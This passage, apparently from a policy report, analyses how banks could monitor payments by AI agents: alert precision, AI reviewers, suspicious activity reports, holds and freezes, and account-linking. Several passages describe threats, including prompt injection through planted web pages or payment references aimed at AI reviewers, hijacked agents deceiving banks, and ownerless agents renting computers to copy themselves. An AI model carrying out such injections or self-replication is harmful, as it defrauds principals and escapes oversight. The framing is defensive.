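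A bank can have few false alerts because it looks at too little. The best documented example is U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States. Its software ranked customers by risk each month, and the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of flagging every customer above a certain risk score. A customer with a high score could therefore escape review because others had even higher scores. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the software's vendor had recommended the fixed number. The bank also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most, which kept the workload manageable for about 30 investigators at a bank with over $340 billion in assets.

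To measure what the caps excluded, the bank's staff sampled activity from just below the cut-off and had investigators review it as though it had raised an alert. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that over the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions led to a SAR. That is an excellent rate by the industry's usual measure, but it also meant that much suspicious activity was falling below the cut-off. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. When it later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late SARs on transactions worth over $700 million, and FinCEN fined it $185 million.

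U.S. Bank also stopped most of the software's rules from raising an alert on an account that had raised one in the past 90 days, even when the earlier alert had led to a SAR. A review of just three of those rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. This policy would be even worse for agents than the bank's other one, because an agent can make thousands of payments in 90 days.

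Sampling below the threshold is good practice and fairly common. In the EY survey, 74% of respondents tested samples above and below the threshold, up from 36% in 2014. However, this finds only misuse that nearly raised an alert. An ownerless agent that pays for its servers in modest, regular amounts might score close to zero and never be sampled. To find it, a bank would have to sample from all its accounts, and if one account in 10,000 were being misused, the bank would review 10,000 accounts on average to find one.

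### The arithmetic of rare events

Rarity also explains why even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on three numbers:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate, the share of all accounts that are misbehaving. The software flags a share s of the misbehaving accounts and a share f of the innocent ones. The top of the fraction counts correct alerts, and the bottom counts all alerts.

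Suppose banks hold 10 million accounts run by agents, and 1,000 of those agents are misbehaving. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent accounts. These numbers are invented, and the detector is probably better than any a bank could build today. It correctly flags 900 accounts and wrongly flags 99,990, which is 1% of the other 9,999,000. Its precision, the share of its 100,890 alerts that are correct, is therefore about 0.9%.

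If each alert takes 30 minutes to review, one pass through the accounts takes about 50,000 hours, which is a year's work for 28 people and 56 hours for every misbehaving agent found. An industry in which 19 banks employ over 14,000 people on AML compliance could staff a yearly pass. A monthly pass would take more than 330 reviewers and could still come too late, because a hijacked agent can empty an account in much less than a month.

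For half the alerts to be correct, the software could flag only about 0.009% of innocent accounts, or one in 11,000. It would have to cut its false alert rate by a factor of more than 100 while still catching 90% of the misbehaving agents. In practice, a bank that raises its threshold to reduce false alerts also loses some correct ones.

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only the number of misbehaving agents.

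| Misbehaving agents among 10 million | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 99,000 | 47.6% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the accounts are innocent in every row. The base rate for agents is unknown and probably differs a lot between kinds of problem. If one agent in a hundred occasionally overspends its mandate, a moderately good detector could be useful. If ownerless agents are a thousand times rarer, nearly all of the same detector's alerts for them would be false. A bank should therefore set separate thresholds for overspending and for ownerless agents.

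A bank can raise the base rate by monitoring only a group of accounts where misuse is more common. Suppose that 500,000 of the 10 million agents are allowed to pay recipients their principals have never approved, and that 800 of the 1,000 misbehaving agents are among them. Applying the detector only to this group would produce 720 correct alerts and 4,992 false ones, a precision of 12.6%. Reviewing them would take under 3,000 hours, but the bank would miss 280 misbehaving agents instead of 100, including all 200 outside the group. This is probably the best option for a bank with few reviewers, although criminals would have an incentive to find out which agents it does not monitor.

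### Adding a second check

A second check greatly raises the odds that a flagged account is misbehaving. Before any check, the odds for a given account are 1 to 9,999. The detector flags 90% of misbehaving accounts and 1% of innocent ones, so an alert multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 111. If an equally good second check also flags the account, it multiplies them by 90 again, to about 1 to 1.2.

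In the example, 810 misbehaving agents and about 1,000 innocent accounts would fail both checks. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, and people have only 1,810 alerts to review, which takes about 900 hours. However, the second check also clears 90 misbehaving agents that the first had flagged.

This works only if the checks are independent, meaning that an innocent account that fails the first is no more likely than other innocent accounts to fail the second. That condition can easily fail. The overnight image purchases by Maria's agent set off three separate rules, but all three alerts had the same innocent cause, that software was doing the shopping, so they were weaker evidence than they might seem. If the second check in the example flagged 30% of the innocent accounts that had failed the first, about 30,000 false alerts would remain and precision would be only 2.6%.

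A bank should therefore use a second check that relies on different information. It could test the payment against a signed mandate, ask the principal, or look at the account's links to other accounts. A fourth rule about payment patterns would probably have flagged Maria's agent again, but her mandate would have cleared it at once if it allowed the agent to spend $40 on images.

### Claims for machine learning

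Nie and colleagues report that a system combining three machine-learning methods brought false positives below 3%, compared with over 95% for rule-based systems. These figures may not measure the same thing. The 95% is a share of alerts, while the 3% could be a share of innocent accounts or transactions, the f in the formula. In the example, an f of 3% would produce about 300,000 false alerts, three times as many as before, with a precision of 0.3%.

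Nie and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.91 for this system. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases caught, and 1 is a perfect score. If the system caught 90% of the laundering, an F1 of 0.91 means that about 92% of its alerts were correct. To achieve this with an f of 3%, about 28% of the test cases would have to be laundering, which is far more than any bank has among its customers. The 3% may instead be a share of alerts. That would be a much more impressive result, but its value to a bank would still depend on how common laundering was in the test.

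Even a carefully built detector is less precise when laundering is rare. Huda and colleagues' detector had a precision of 84% on simulated payments, where laundering was unusually common. At the much lower rate they cite for some real banks, the formula puts its precision at only about 13%, which would still be very good by AML standards.

Some ways of scoring a detector hide the problem. Jensen and Iosifidis warn against accuracy, the share of all cases that the software classifies correctly. In the example with 1,000 misbehaving agents, software that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate. A more common measure, the area under the ROC curve, compares s with f at every possible threshold. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector can score close to the maximum and still have a precision below 1%. When the target behaviour is very rare, Jensen and Iosifidis suggest plotting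 precision against the share of real cases caught.

The source of a study's labels also matters. Zhang and Trubey, whose work Jensen and Iosifidis review, trained six models on 6,113 alarms from an American financial institution, which had reported 34 of them to the authorities. The models learned to predict what the institution's investigators would decide. This could save the investigators time, but the models may also copy their mistakes. And since the models were trained only on customers the old rules flagged, they may be poor at finding suspicious customers the rules missed.

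Jullum and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. They added 16,192 unflagged transactions to 16,942 that a Norwegian bank's system had flagged, and the model improved. But they had to treat the added transactions as legitimate, so any laundering among them would have taught the model to ignore laundering. They also proposed comparing systems by fixing the share of real cases that each must catch and counting the alerts each needs to do it. A bank can convert that count directly into reviewers' hours.

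All these studies used stored data. In a live test, customers change their behaviour and the right answer in some cases isn't known yet. A convincing trial would run the old rules and the new model on the same accounts for several months. Reviewers would judge the alerts without knowing which system had raised them. They would also check a sample of activity that neither system had flagged, because otherwise a model could seem better just by raising fewer alerts.

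Nie and colleagues describe a study with a smaller claim that is easier to believe. It adjusted the thresholds of existing rules and reduced alerts by 5.4% without losing any detected suspicious activity. In the example, this would save about 2,700 of the 50,000 hours.

### AI reviewers

Instead of raising fewer alerts, a bank could have AI review them. McKinsey says that tools that help human investigators raise productivity by 15% to 20%. For AI agents that handle a case from alert to closure, it puts the gain at 200% to 2,000%, because one person can typically supervise 20 or more of them. It also says that people should need to step in on fewer than 15% to 20% of cases. If people reviewed 20% of the alerts in the example, the work would fall from 50,000 hours to about 10,000. McKinsey bases these figures on its experience with banks, but it sells this kind of advice, and it gives no error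 rates to show how often the agents decide cases correctly.

*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* describes a prototype built with a Danish financial technology start-up. The prototype sorts an alert, assembles the case and drafts a report in under a minute, a task that takes a person about two hours. In the paper's hypothetical example, a small games company gets 450,000 alerts a year. Reviewing them by hand would take 900,000 hours, or more than 480 staff. The AI would cost about $600 a year, and six to eight people would be needed to oversee it.

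The comparison exaggerates the savings. The paper assumes two hours for every alert, but that figure is a benchmark for preparing a suspicious transaction report, and analysts dismiss most alerts long before that stage. At 30 minutes per alert, the total would be 225,000 hours. That is still far more than a small company could staff, so the basic argument holds.

The more serious gap is that the evaluation did not measure how often the prototype reached the right conclusion, although compliance specialists found its reports useful. In one example, two cryptocurrency wallets had repeatedly traded digital collectibles with each other for about $60 to $65. The system flagged this as possible market manipulation and prepared a report for the authorities. That may have been correct, but repeated small payments between the same two wallets are also normal for an agent that buys from one supplier.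 A system that routinely flags this pattern could report many honest agents. The prototype used a small model from 2025, and current models would probably assess such cases better.

If the bank has no record of what Maria told her agent, even a better AI reviewer has to guess whether she wanted the images, just as a human would. But it could message her and read her reply, and its ability to do this thousands of times a day may be its most useful feature.

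AI reviewers can also make errors that a team of people would be less likely to make:

- Small mistakes can add up over a long case. If a review has five steps and the AI gets each right 95% of the time, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.
- Copies of one model share its blind spots. Ten human analysts might disagree about a strange case, but ten copies will often make the same mistake, so a criminal who gets past one can get past them all. McKinsey recommends a quality-checking agent in every group. If that agent runs on the same model and reads the same file, it is not an independent check.
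- Criminals can manipulate them. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *CyberAId*, a proposal for AI security teams at financial firms, list prompt injection and the planting of false information in an AI's reference material among the threats. A hijacked agent could, for instance, put hidden instructions to the reviewer in a payment reference.

Banks would have trouble noticing wrongly closed alerts. McKinsey suggests checking a sample of the AI's work. Suppose the AI closes 80,000 of the alerts in the example, including 90 of the 900 correct ones. A random sample of 1,000 closed alerts would contain about one of those 90 on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. A bank would learn more by adding cases with known answers to the queue, such as payments from a red-team exercise, and counting how many the AI closes.

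AI review therefore removes much of the labour of checking alerts, so a bank that uses it can set lower thresholds. But the bank then has one less reason to write good rules. The rules in the Danish prototype raised over 3 million alerts on 816,227 transactions, an average of nearly four each. If the AI passed even a small fraction of that many alerts on to people, staff at the bank or at the authority that receives its reports would again have more work than they could do.

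### When false alarms are worth having

An alert is worth reviewing if the chance that it is correct, multiplied by the harm the bank could prevent, exceeds the cost of the review, so low precision is not always a reason to raise the threshold. In the example, if a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the bank spends about $3,400 for each misbehaving agent it finds. That is worth spending to stop an agent from sending $50,000 to a thief, but not to stop one from buying expensive eggs. If AI could do the same review for 10 cents an alert, the bank would spend only about $11 for each misbehaving agent it finds.

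Banks accept very inefficient sanctions screening because they fear the consequences of a miss. Banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey screened payments and customers against the US government's sanctions lists. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks had no true customer matches. The surveyed banks still employed over 915 people and spent roughly $173 million on complying with US sanctions.

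Harm to customers matters too, and it depends on what the bank does after an alert. Fatouros and colleagues propose letting AI take reversible steps by itself, sending uncertain cases to a person, and requiring explicit human approval for severe actions that are hard to undo. A bank could apply this idea to agents by holding a payment until the principal confirms it on their phone. If this took ten seconds, the 99,990 innocent customers in the example would lose less than 280 hours in total, whereas closing their accounts on the same evidence would be indefensible.

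People who get too many requests for confirmation start to approve them without reading. False alarms also keep falling on the same unusual accounts. If errors were random, a monthly check with an f of 1% would flag an innocent customer about once every eight years, but someone like Maria, whose agent works at night, might get a request every month. The bank should record her answers and adjust the rule for her agent.

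False alarms are most worth tolerating when the aim is to catch an ownerless agent that might do serious harm, for example by renting computers to copy itself onto. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the bank, so a bank that weighs only its own losses would set the threshold too high, and regulators would probably have to require a lower one. The first response could be mild, such as asking the owner to confirm that they are in charge and pausing new purchases if nobody answers. Even a pause is not fully reversible, because some owners who don't answer will only be on holiday, and a cloud company may delete the data on their servers when the rent stops.

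## Reporting suspicion and stopping payments

Once a reviewer agrees that an alert on an agent looks suspicious, the bank has to decide whether to report the activity and whether to stop the payment. These are separate decisions in American law, because a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not freeze any money and a bank may hold a payment without filing one.

### When a bank must report an agent

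A bank must file a SAR for transactions of $5,000 or more if it suspects a crime or evasion of the reporting laws, or sees unusual activity that it cannot explain. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the government's online text of the rule, also covers attempted transactions, so a bank might have to report a payment that its own software blocked. The bank has 30 or 60 days to file, but if a crime is ongoing and needs immediate attention, it must also telephone law enforcement at once.

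Suppose Maria lets her agent spend $1,200 on a laptop, but her bank does not enforce the limit and the agent spends $6,000 on computing time instead. The money is Maria's own, and nobody tried to avoid a report. But designers don't usually rent that much computing power, so the bank asks her about it. Her answer largely decides whether it must file:

- Maria says she wanted the computing time for an animation project. The bank has its explanation and files nothing.
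- Maria says the agent misunderstood her. This is bad news for Maria, but it is still a reasonable explanation, so the bank probably has no duty to report.
- Maria says a planted web page tricked the agent. Someone may have committed fraud, so the bank should report it.
- Nobody answers. The spending remains unexplained, and the bank probably has to report it.

An agent that exceeds its mandate would usually not qualify for a report if nobody suspects a crime. The rule's opening words support this reading because they cover transactions "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". A bank may also file voluntarily, for example on a smaller sum, but the same condition applies. The rule suits ownerless agents slightly better because nobody is there to explain their payments, but the payments must first look odd enough for the bank to ask.

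Exchanges and other companies that move cryptocurrency for customers generally follow a different rule. eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* sets a lower reporting threshold of $2,000 and adds a ground for reporting customers who use the business to facilitate crime. But it omits activity that is merely unusual for the customer, the ground that best fits a straying agent.

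If an agent pays from a self-hosted wallet, there may be no firm with a duty to report. FinCEN proposed rules for these wallets in 2020 but formally dropped them in October 2026 (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*).

### Secrecy and legal protection

The ban on telling customers about a SAR also covers any information that would reveal that one exists. Even if a party to a lawsuit subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to hand it over and must tell FinCEN about the request. The bank can still ask a customer about a payment, as long as it does not mention the report.

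Asking a customer about a suspicious payment is riskier when the customer uses an agent. If Maria's agent manages her email, it will receive the bank's question, and a hijacked agent could reply that Maria approved everything. A launderer could instruct an agent to watch for such questions and empty the account within seconds of receiving one. A bank should therefore hold the money before it asks, and ask through a channel the agent cannot use.

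Federal law protects a bank from lawsuits over its suspicious activity reports, but federal courts have disagreed about the scope of that protection, according to Money Laundering News' *Just how safe is the SAR safe harbor provision* (2018). Willkie's *Safe Harbor Provision*, a law firm's guide, adds that some courts have required the bank to act in good faith.

The protection covers reporting a possible violation of law to the government. It might not cover a bank that reported an agent only for ignoring its owner's wishes, so a new duty to report agents would need its own protection. The rule also does not protect a bank from a lawsuit by a customer whose account it froze by mistake.

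Banks also don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, as FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four other regulators, confirms. This saves work, but records of why agents' strange payments turned out to be innocent would help banks write better rules.

### How heavy fines can make reports useless

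A government that worried about rogue agents might order banks to report them and heavily fine any bank that missed one. The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed how this approach can backfire. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when the wolf arrives. In the model, one bank and one government deal with a payment that may be laundering:

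1. The bank pays to monitor the payment and sees either a warning sign or none. The sign is sometimes wrong.
2. The bank decides whether to report. Each report costs it money.
3. The government knows only whether the bank reported, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

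As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are laundering. Monitoring costs $20 per payment and produces a warning for 90% of the laundering payments and 10% of the innocent ones, or 1,080 warnings in total. Each report costs $100. If the bank reports only the payments with warnings, and the government investigates 74% of the reported payments and 1% of the rest, the government catches about 67 of the 100 laundering payments.

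The bank also risks fines on the 8,920 payments without a warning, because ten of them are laundering. The expected fine for leaving one unreported is the chance that it is laundering (10 in 8,920), times the chance that the government investigates (1%), times the fine. If the fine is more than $8.92 million, the expected fine exceeds the $100 cost of a report, so it is cheaper for the bank to report every payment.

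| Fine for missing a case | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Does not monitor | 0 | About 9 |
| About $340,000 to $8.9 million | Reports payments with a warning | 1,080 | About 67 |
| More than $8.9 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | About 9 |

The government carries out about 892 investigations in every row. When the bank reports everything, the government can't use the reports to decide where to look, so its investigations find no more launderers than random checks would. Reporting everything is worse for society than reporting nothing, because it catches the same number of launderers and adds the cost of monitoring and paperwork.

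Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing too many. The model also implies, less intuitively, that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime more thoroughly anyway, which makes it more likely to catch a bank that failed to report, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive.

The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. Takáts points out that American fines and reports rose after the Patriot Act while money laundering prosecutions fell, but a lot else changed in law enforcement after 2001. Two Italian studies reached different conclusions:

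- Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012–13 with banks they did not. Inspected banks went on to file more reports, especially if the supervisor took some action against them, and the increase included high-quality reports. The researchers worked for the central bank and its FIU, which carried out the inspections, but they also had unusually detailed data.
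- dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied 2009–2012, just after Italy told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that false reports had probably increased while missed cases fell. They inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, since nobody can count these directly.

These results can both be true, because pressure may improve reporting when banks are doing too little and worsen it when they are already nervous. A sensible regulator would check the quality of reports before raising a fine, rather than assume that more reports are better.

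AI could make crying wolf more likely because it makes reports so cheap. If software cut the cost of a report in the example from $100 to 10 cents, the bank would report everything once the fine passed about $8,900. But the bank would still spend $20 on monitoring each payment only if the fine were over $220,000, so no fine could get it both to monitor and to be selective. AI would make monitoring cheaper too, but in this example the cost would have to fall below 80 cents per payment for a fine to achieve both. A fee of $3 per report would also solve the problem.

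A duty to report agents would be especially vulnerable to defensive reporting, because banks have only weak signs of whether an agent is misbehaving and the public may demand severe penalties after a frightening incident. But a report in the model is a simple yes or no, while a real suspicious activity report (SAR) describes what happened. If reports on agents included good evidence, investigators could sort the serious ones from the defensive ones, and extra reports would do less damage.

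### How much investigators use the reports

Banks and other firms already file millions of SARs a year. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts about 4.1 million for 2025, up 8% from the year before. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million for the fiscal year, which began three months earlier. The different dates probably don't account for the whole gap, and neither publication explains it.

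Two widely quoted figures give opposite impressions of whether these reports are useful. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* states that the agency's criminal investigators searched BSA data in 94% of their cases. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that SARs started only 11.7% of the agency's investigations.

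Both figures can be right because they measure different things. An investigator who already suspects a restaurant owner of hiding income will routinely search the database for the owner's name. That counts towards the 94%, even if a former employee's tip started the case and the search found nothing new. The 11.7% counts only cases that began with a report.

Anthony slightly misreads the second figure. The 11.7% is the share of investigations started by any Bank Secrecy Act report, including cash reports. SARs started 89.3% of those cases, or about 10.4% of all investigations. Anthony's estimate of 275 investigations matches the lower percentage, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

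| In 100 typical IRS criminal investigations | Number |
|---|---|
| Investigators searched the database | 94 |
| The main subject appeared in at least one SAR | 80 |
| A report of any kind started the case | 12 |
| A SAR started the case | 10 |

If the figure of 275 is right, about one SAR in 17,000 led the IRS to open a case. That is a low rate, but the IRS is only one of 464 agencies that can use FinCEN's search tool, and a SAR can be useful without starting a case. FinCEN also reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to the reports, though it does not say how often a report came first. Anthony's other denominator, 28.7 million, is a worse basis for judging SARs because most of those filings are cash reports, which banks must make whether or not they suspect anything.

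By the IRS's own count, the data started about one case in nine. The IRS therefore also overstates the data's role when the head of its criminal investigators calls it "often the first signal that something isn't right" in a press release (IRS, 2026). The reports seem to be much better at helping investigators who already have a suspect than at finding new suspects. That would be a serious weakness for monitoring agents, since there may be no victim or informant to start a case against an ownerless agent.

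Experience with cash reports suggests that banks should not have to report every agent payment above a fixed amount. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that firms filed about 167 million cash reports between 2014 and 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also download the data to their own systems. During 2023, agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports through either the portal or their own systems.

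Banks would also need to know which of their reports on agents were useful. For an earlier review, GAO interviewed 46 representatives of financial firms and industry groups, who wanted more tips on writing SARs and more updates on current threats. FinCEN surveys the agencies that use its data, and about 90% of respondents in the latest survey called the data valuable. But GAO found response rates of only 2% to 10% in the surveys for 2018 to 2022, and people who find the data useful are probably more likely to respond.

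### What a report on an agent should contain

A normal SAR would identify the account holder and describe the payments. For an agent, this might leave out the most useful facts. An investigator who reads that Maria spent $6,000 on computing time cannot tell whether to look for a fraudster, a software fault or a hijacker. A better report would add five things:

| Information | What it would help to establish | Who has it |
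|---|---|---|
| The AI model and the software that runs it | Whether other agents have the same fault | The agent's provider, or a registration scheme |
| The operator and principal | Who can explain or stop the agent | The bank, if the customer registered the agent |
| The mandate, including any changes | Whether the agent broke its limits | The principal, and any firm that checks it |
| Logs from shortly before the payment | What the agent read, and why it paid | The agent's provider |
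| Linked accounts and wallets | Where the money came from and went | Banks, exchanges and blockchain tracing companies |

The logs matter most when an agent has been hijacked, because they may contain the planted instruction. They could also contain Maria's medical questions or a client's unpublished designs, so a bank should ask only for the parts relevant to the payment. An agent's explanation of why it paid is weaker evidence than a record of what it did, since a language model can give a plausible explanation that is wrong.

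Banks don't hold most of this information, so a duty that applied only to them would produce reports with little detail. Agent providers would have to keep logs for a set period and supply them on request. Standard fields would also make it easier to find patterns across reports. If forty banks each reported one strange payment and named the same software version, a computer could detect the pattern even if every bank thought its own case was trivial.

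### Who should receive it

Sending these reports to the FIU would be simplest. Banks already have a secure connection to it, the secrecy rules already apply, and it can exchange information with FIUs abroad. But the people who use its reports are mostly looking for criminals. If Maria's agent misread an instruction, it would be unfair to put her name in a database that hundreds of law enforcement agencies can search. Large numbers of reports about software faults would also make the reports of crime harder to find.

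An AI safety body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be better at reading logs and recognising a fault that appears in several companies' agents. It would not normally need to know the customer's name. But these bodies were set up to study models, and they cannot freeze an account or compel a bank to explain a payment. They would need new legal powers, or at least an arrangement with an agency that already has such powers.

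The developer could often act fastest. It might be able to fix the fault for every user, or suspend one agent's access to the model within minutes. But a developer has a commercial reason to play down a fault in its product, and it cannot switch off a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. The bank would also have to avoid revealing a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it contacted the developer, especially if the developer was involved in the suspicious payments.

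The best arrangement would probably depend on what the bank suspects. It should report suspected crimes to the FIU, as it does now. If an agent has only exceeded its mandate, the bank should tell the principal, and send the developer and a safety body a report that omits the customer's name. If an ownerless agent is buying a lot of computing power, the bank should report it to both the FIU and the safety body, because neither is likely to have enough information and authority alone.

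### Reports are too slow to stop an agent

Maria's agent once made 400 payments of 10 cents in three hours. At that rate, an agent would make 96,000 payments and spend $9,600 in the 30 days a bank has to file its first report. Under FinCEN's optional schedule for continuing suspicious activity, the next report is due on day 150, by which time the agent would have made 480,000 payments and spent $48,000. Calling the police is much faster than filing a report, but it doesn't stop the payments either.

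Agents also transact when compliance staff are off duty. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, told a House committee in September that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Banks that connect to such systems would need round-the-clock controls too.

FinCEN's Rapid Response Program shows that authorities can recover stolen money if they act quickly. It works with police and foreign FIUs to stop the proceeds of online fraud, including email scams against businesses. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million. FinCEN's partners froze $182.2 million, about half, and returned $95.5 million of it during the year.

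This is impressive, but the programme's 815 transactions were large, averaging about $445,000 each. Nobody will organise an international recall for a hijacked agent's $40 payment. The process also relies on someone noticing a loss and complaining, so it would do nothing about an agent that spends its own earnings. For small payments, the bank's software has to act before the money leaves.

### Hold, cap, revoke or freeze

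Consider the small business from RUSI's example, whose agent may settle routine invoices below £1,000. It receives an invoice for £900 with new bank details and tries to pay. The bank has four main ways to respond:

| Response | What happens | Harm if the bank is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | This payment waits until the owner confirms it | A supplier gets paid late |
| Cap | The agent may pay only known suppliers, up to £200 a day | The owner has to pay some bills personally |
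| Revoke | The agent cannot pay anyone, but the owner still can | The business has to manage without its agent until it restores the permission |
| Freeze | Nobody can take money out of the account | Staff and landlord may go unpaid |

A hold is the obvious response here, because one phone call to the supplier can establish whether the changed details are genuine. If several more invoices arrive with changed details, a cap on the agent's payments would limit the damage while the owner investigates. Revoking the agent's authority to pay makes sense once someone confirms that an attacker controls it. The bank should freeze the account only if it seems to contain criminal money or the attacker also has the owner's login.

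These choices depend on the bank being able to tell the agent from its owner. If the agent has its own registered key, the bank can block that key and let the owner keep making payments. If the agent uses the owner's password, the bank may have to block both. Honest owners therefore have a good reason to register their agents, since a registered agent can go wrong without shutting down the whole business.

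Stopping payments can conflict with an investigation. Criminals learn from a freeze that someone is watching, and police may prefer to see where the money goes. Congress has created a safe harbor for banks that follow official requests to keep an account open (U.S. Code, 2020). A few more weeks of evidence may be worth the risk when a person is laundering money slowly, but waiting is usually harder to justify when an agent could empty the account or copy itself to rented computers overnight.

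### The danger of a single off-switch

Denton's proposal treats cutting off financial access as a "kill switch" for dangerous agents. Davidovic and Tourpe, writing for the IMF, agree that payment systems need ways to interrupt agents, since a completed payment may be irreversible. But they argue against one central switch and want several firms along the payment chain to have their own controls, with mild responses available before severe ones and clear rules on who may use each.

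They also argue that if one computer decides whether every agent may pay, a fault in it could stop all the agents, or leave them all running during an emergency. With separate controls, a bank could still hold a payment if the card network's system failed, and a stablecoin issuer could freeze a wallet if the company relaying the wallet's payments did nothing.

Davidovic and Tourpe warn that attackers could trigger a switch that stops payments in order to deny service to honest users. They might not need to break into it. For example, a shop could send small sums from a known criminal's wallet to a competitor's agent to make the agent look like part of a laundering scheme. If the system froze accounts automatically, the competitor might be unable to buy stock on the busiest day of the year. Holding only the suspicious sums would prevent most of this harm.

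Stock markets already have mechanisms to interrupt automated trading. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that these rely on regulated firms, central control and clear responsibility, all of which may be missing when an agent works across several platforms. Human approval is a sensible safeguard for large payments, but people cannot keep up if thousands of agents go wrong at once, and delaying a payment can leave a company short of money it was expecting.

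The main weakness of distributed control is that an agent can look for a firm that has not acted. If its bank revokes its access, it might still have a card from another company or stablecoins in a wallet. Firms would have to warn one another quickly, but if each automatically blocked an agent whenever another firm did, one mistake would cut the agent off everywhere, just as it would with a single central switch. A reasonable compromise would be for each firm to impose a short hold when another firm warns it, and to check the evidence itself before doing anything more severe.

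### Mistaken freezes and unwanted customers

A mistaken freeze can do more harm than the payment it was meant to stop. If an agent overspends by $300 and the bank freezes its owner's account for a week, the owner could miss rent and payroll, leaving employees unable to buy food. The bank might still record the freeze as a success because it prevented another $300 purchase.

Nobody seems to know how often this happens. FinCEN's annual review counts the money that its partners froze and returned, but not the innocent people who lost access to their accounts. Anthony fairly criticizes the review for leaving out the harm to people who lost their accounts because of the reporting system, but does not estimate that harm either. Even prominent people can come under suspicion by mistake. Takáts cites Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, who was falsely reported for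 money laundering.

SAR secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. If a bank explained exactly why it had closed an account, it might reveal that it had filed a report, so the customer may get a vague letter and not know what to dispute. When an agent breaches its mandate, a bank could reduce this problem by treating the breach as a customer service matter and keeping it out of the SAR system. It could then tell the owner which payment broke which limit.

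A bank might also decide to refuse agents. Suppose an account earns the bank $50 a year, but its agent sets off two alerts a year that cost $30 each to review. The bank loses $10 a year on the account even if the agent never does anything wrong. With a small chance of a large fine as well, a ban on agents looks prudent. The incentives resemble those in Takáts's model, because the bank can be fined for missing a bad agent but loses almost nothing by turning away a good one.

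Such a ban would hurt people who have good reasons to use an agent, such as someone whose disability makes online banking difficult. It would probably also make agents harder for the bank to monitor, because some customers would share their passwords with an agent without telling the bank, and others would move to self-hosted wallets.

Regulators could make bans less attractive to banks by promising not to fine a bank that missed a bad agent despite following reasonable procedures, and by requiring banks to compensate customers whose accounts they froze without good grounds. Holds could expire after a day or two unless a person renewed them, and customers could have a right to appeal to someone who had not made the original decision. Banks should also have to publish how many agents they block and how many of those decisions they later reverse, because a bank that never reverses one probably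 has a bad appeals process.

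## Linking accounts to find agents under common control

When a bank revokes an agent's permission to pay, whoever runs the agent may still run many others through accounts at other banks. To find them, AML specialists have to work out which accounts are under common control, even if each is in a different name. They do this with network analytics, in which they look for suspicious patterns in the links among accounts instead of in one account alone.

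### Six accounts at three banks

Suppose someone runs six agents, each with a bank account in a different name, and passes money between them to make a fake online marketplace look busy. Accounts A and B are at Bank 1, C and F at Bank 2, and D and E at Bank 3. Among other, ordinary payments, the agents make these seven:

| Day | Payment | Amount | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | $1,400 | Bank 1 |
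| 2 | A to C | $1,300 | Banks 1 and 2 |
| 5 | B to D | $1,360 | Banks 1 and 3 |
| 6 | C to D | $1,260 | Banks 2 and 3 |
| 9 | D to E | $2,560 | Bank 3 |
| 12 | E to F | $2,500 | Banks 2 and 3 |
| 15 | F to A | $2,450 | Banks 1 and 2 |

No account looks odd by itself. A could be a small business that pays two freelancers and has a client, F. The freelancers might rent equipment from D, which pays a supplier, E. The sums are modest, and the money stays in each account for at least three days, so it would not trigger a rule that flags money leaving as soon as it arrives.

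Taken together, the payments make much less sense. A sends out $2,700 and gets $2,450 back, and the remaining $250 is still in the other five accounts. Real businesses sometimes trade in a circle, but they would be unlikely to repeat this one every fortnight.

Each bank sees only four of the seven payments, so none can follow the money all the way round. Bank 3 knows that B and C paid D, but not that A funded them. Bank 1 knows that A funded B and C, but cannot see the money go from D to E to F.

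Someone with all the data could draw it as a payment graph. Each account is a node, and each payment is an edge, an arrow from payer to recipient with an amount and a date. Investigators look for a few standard shapes:

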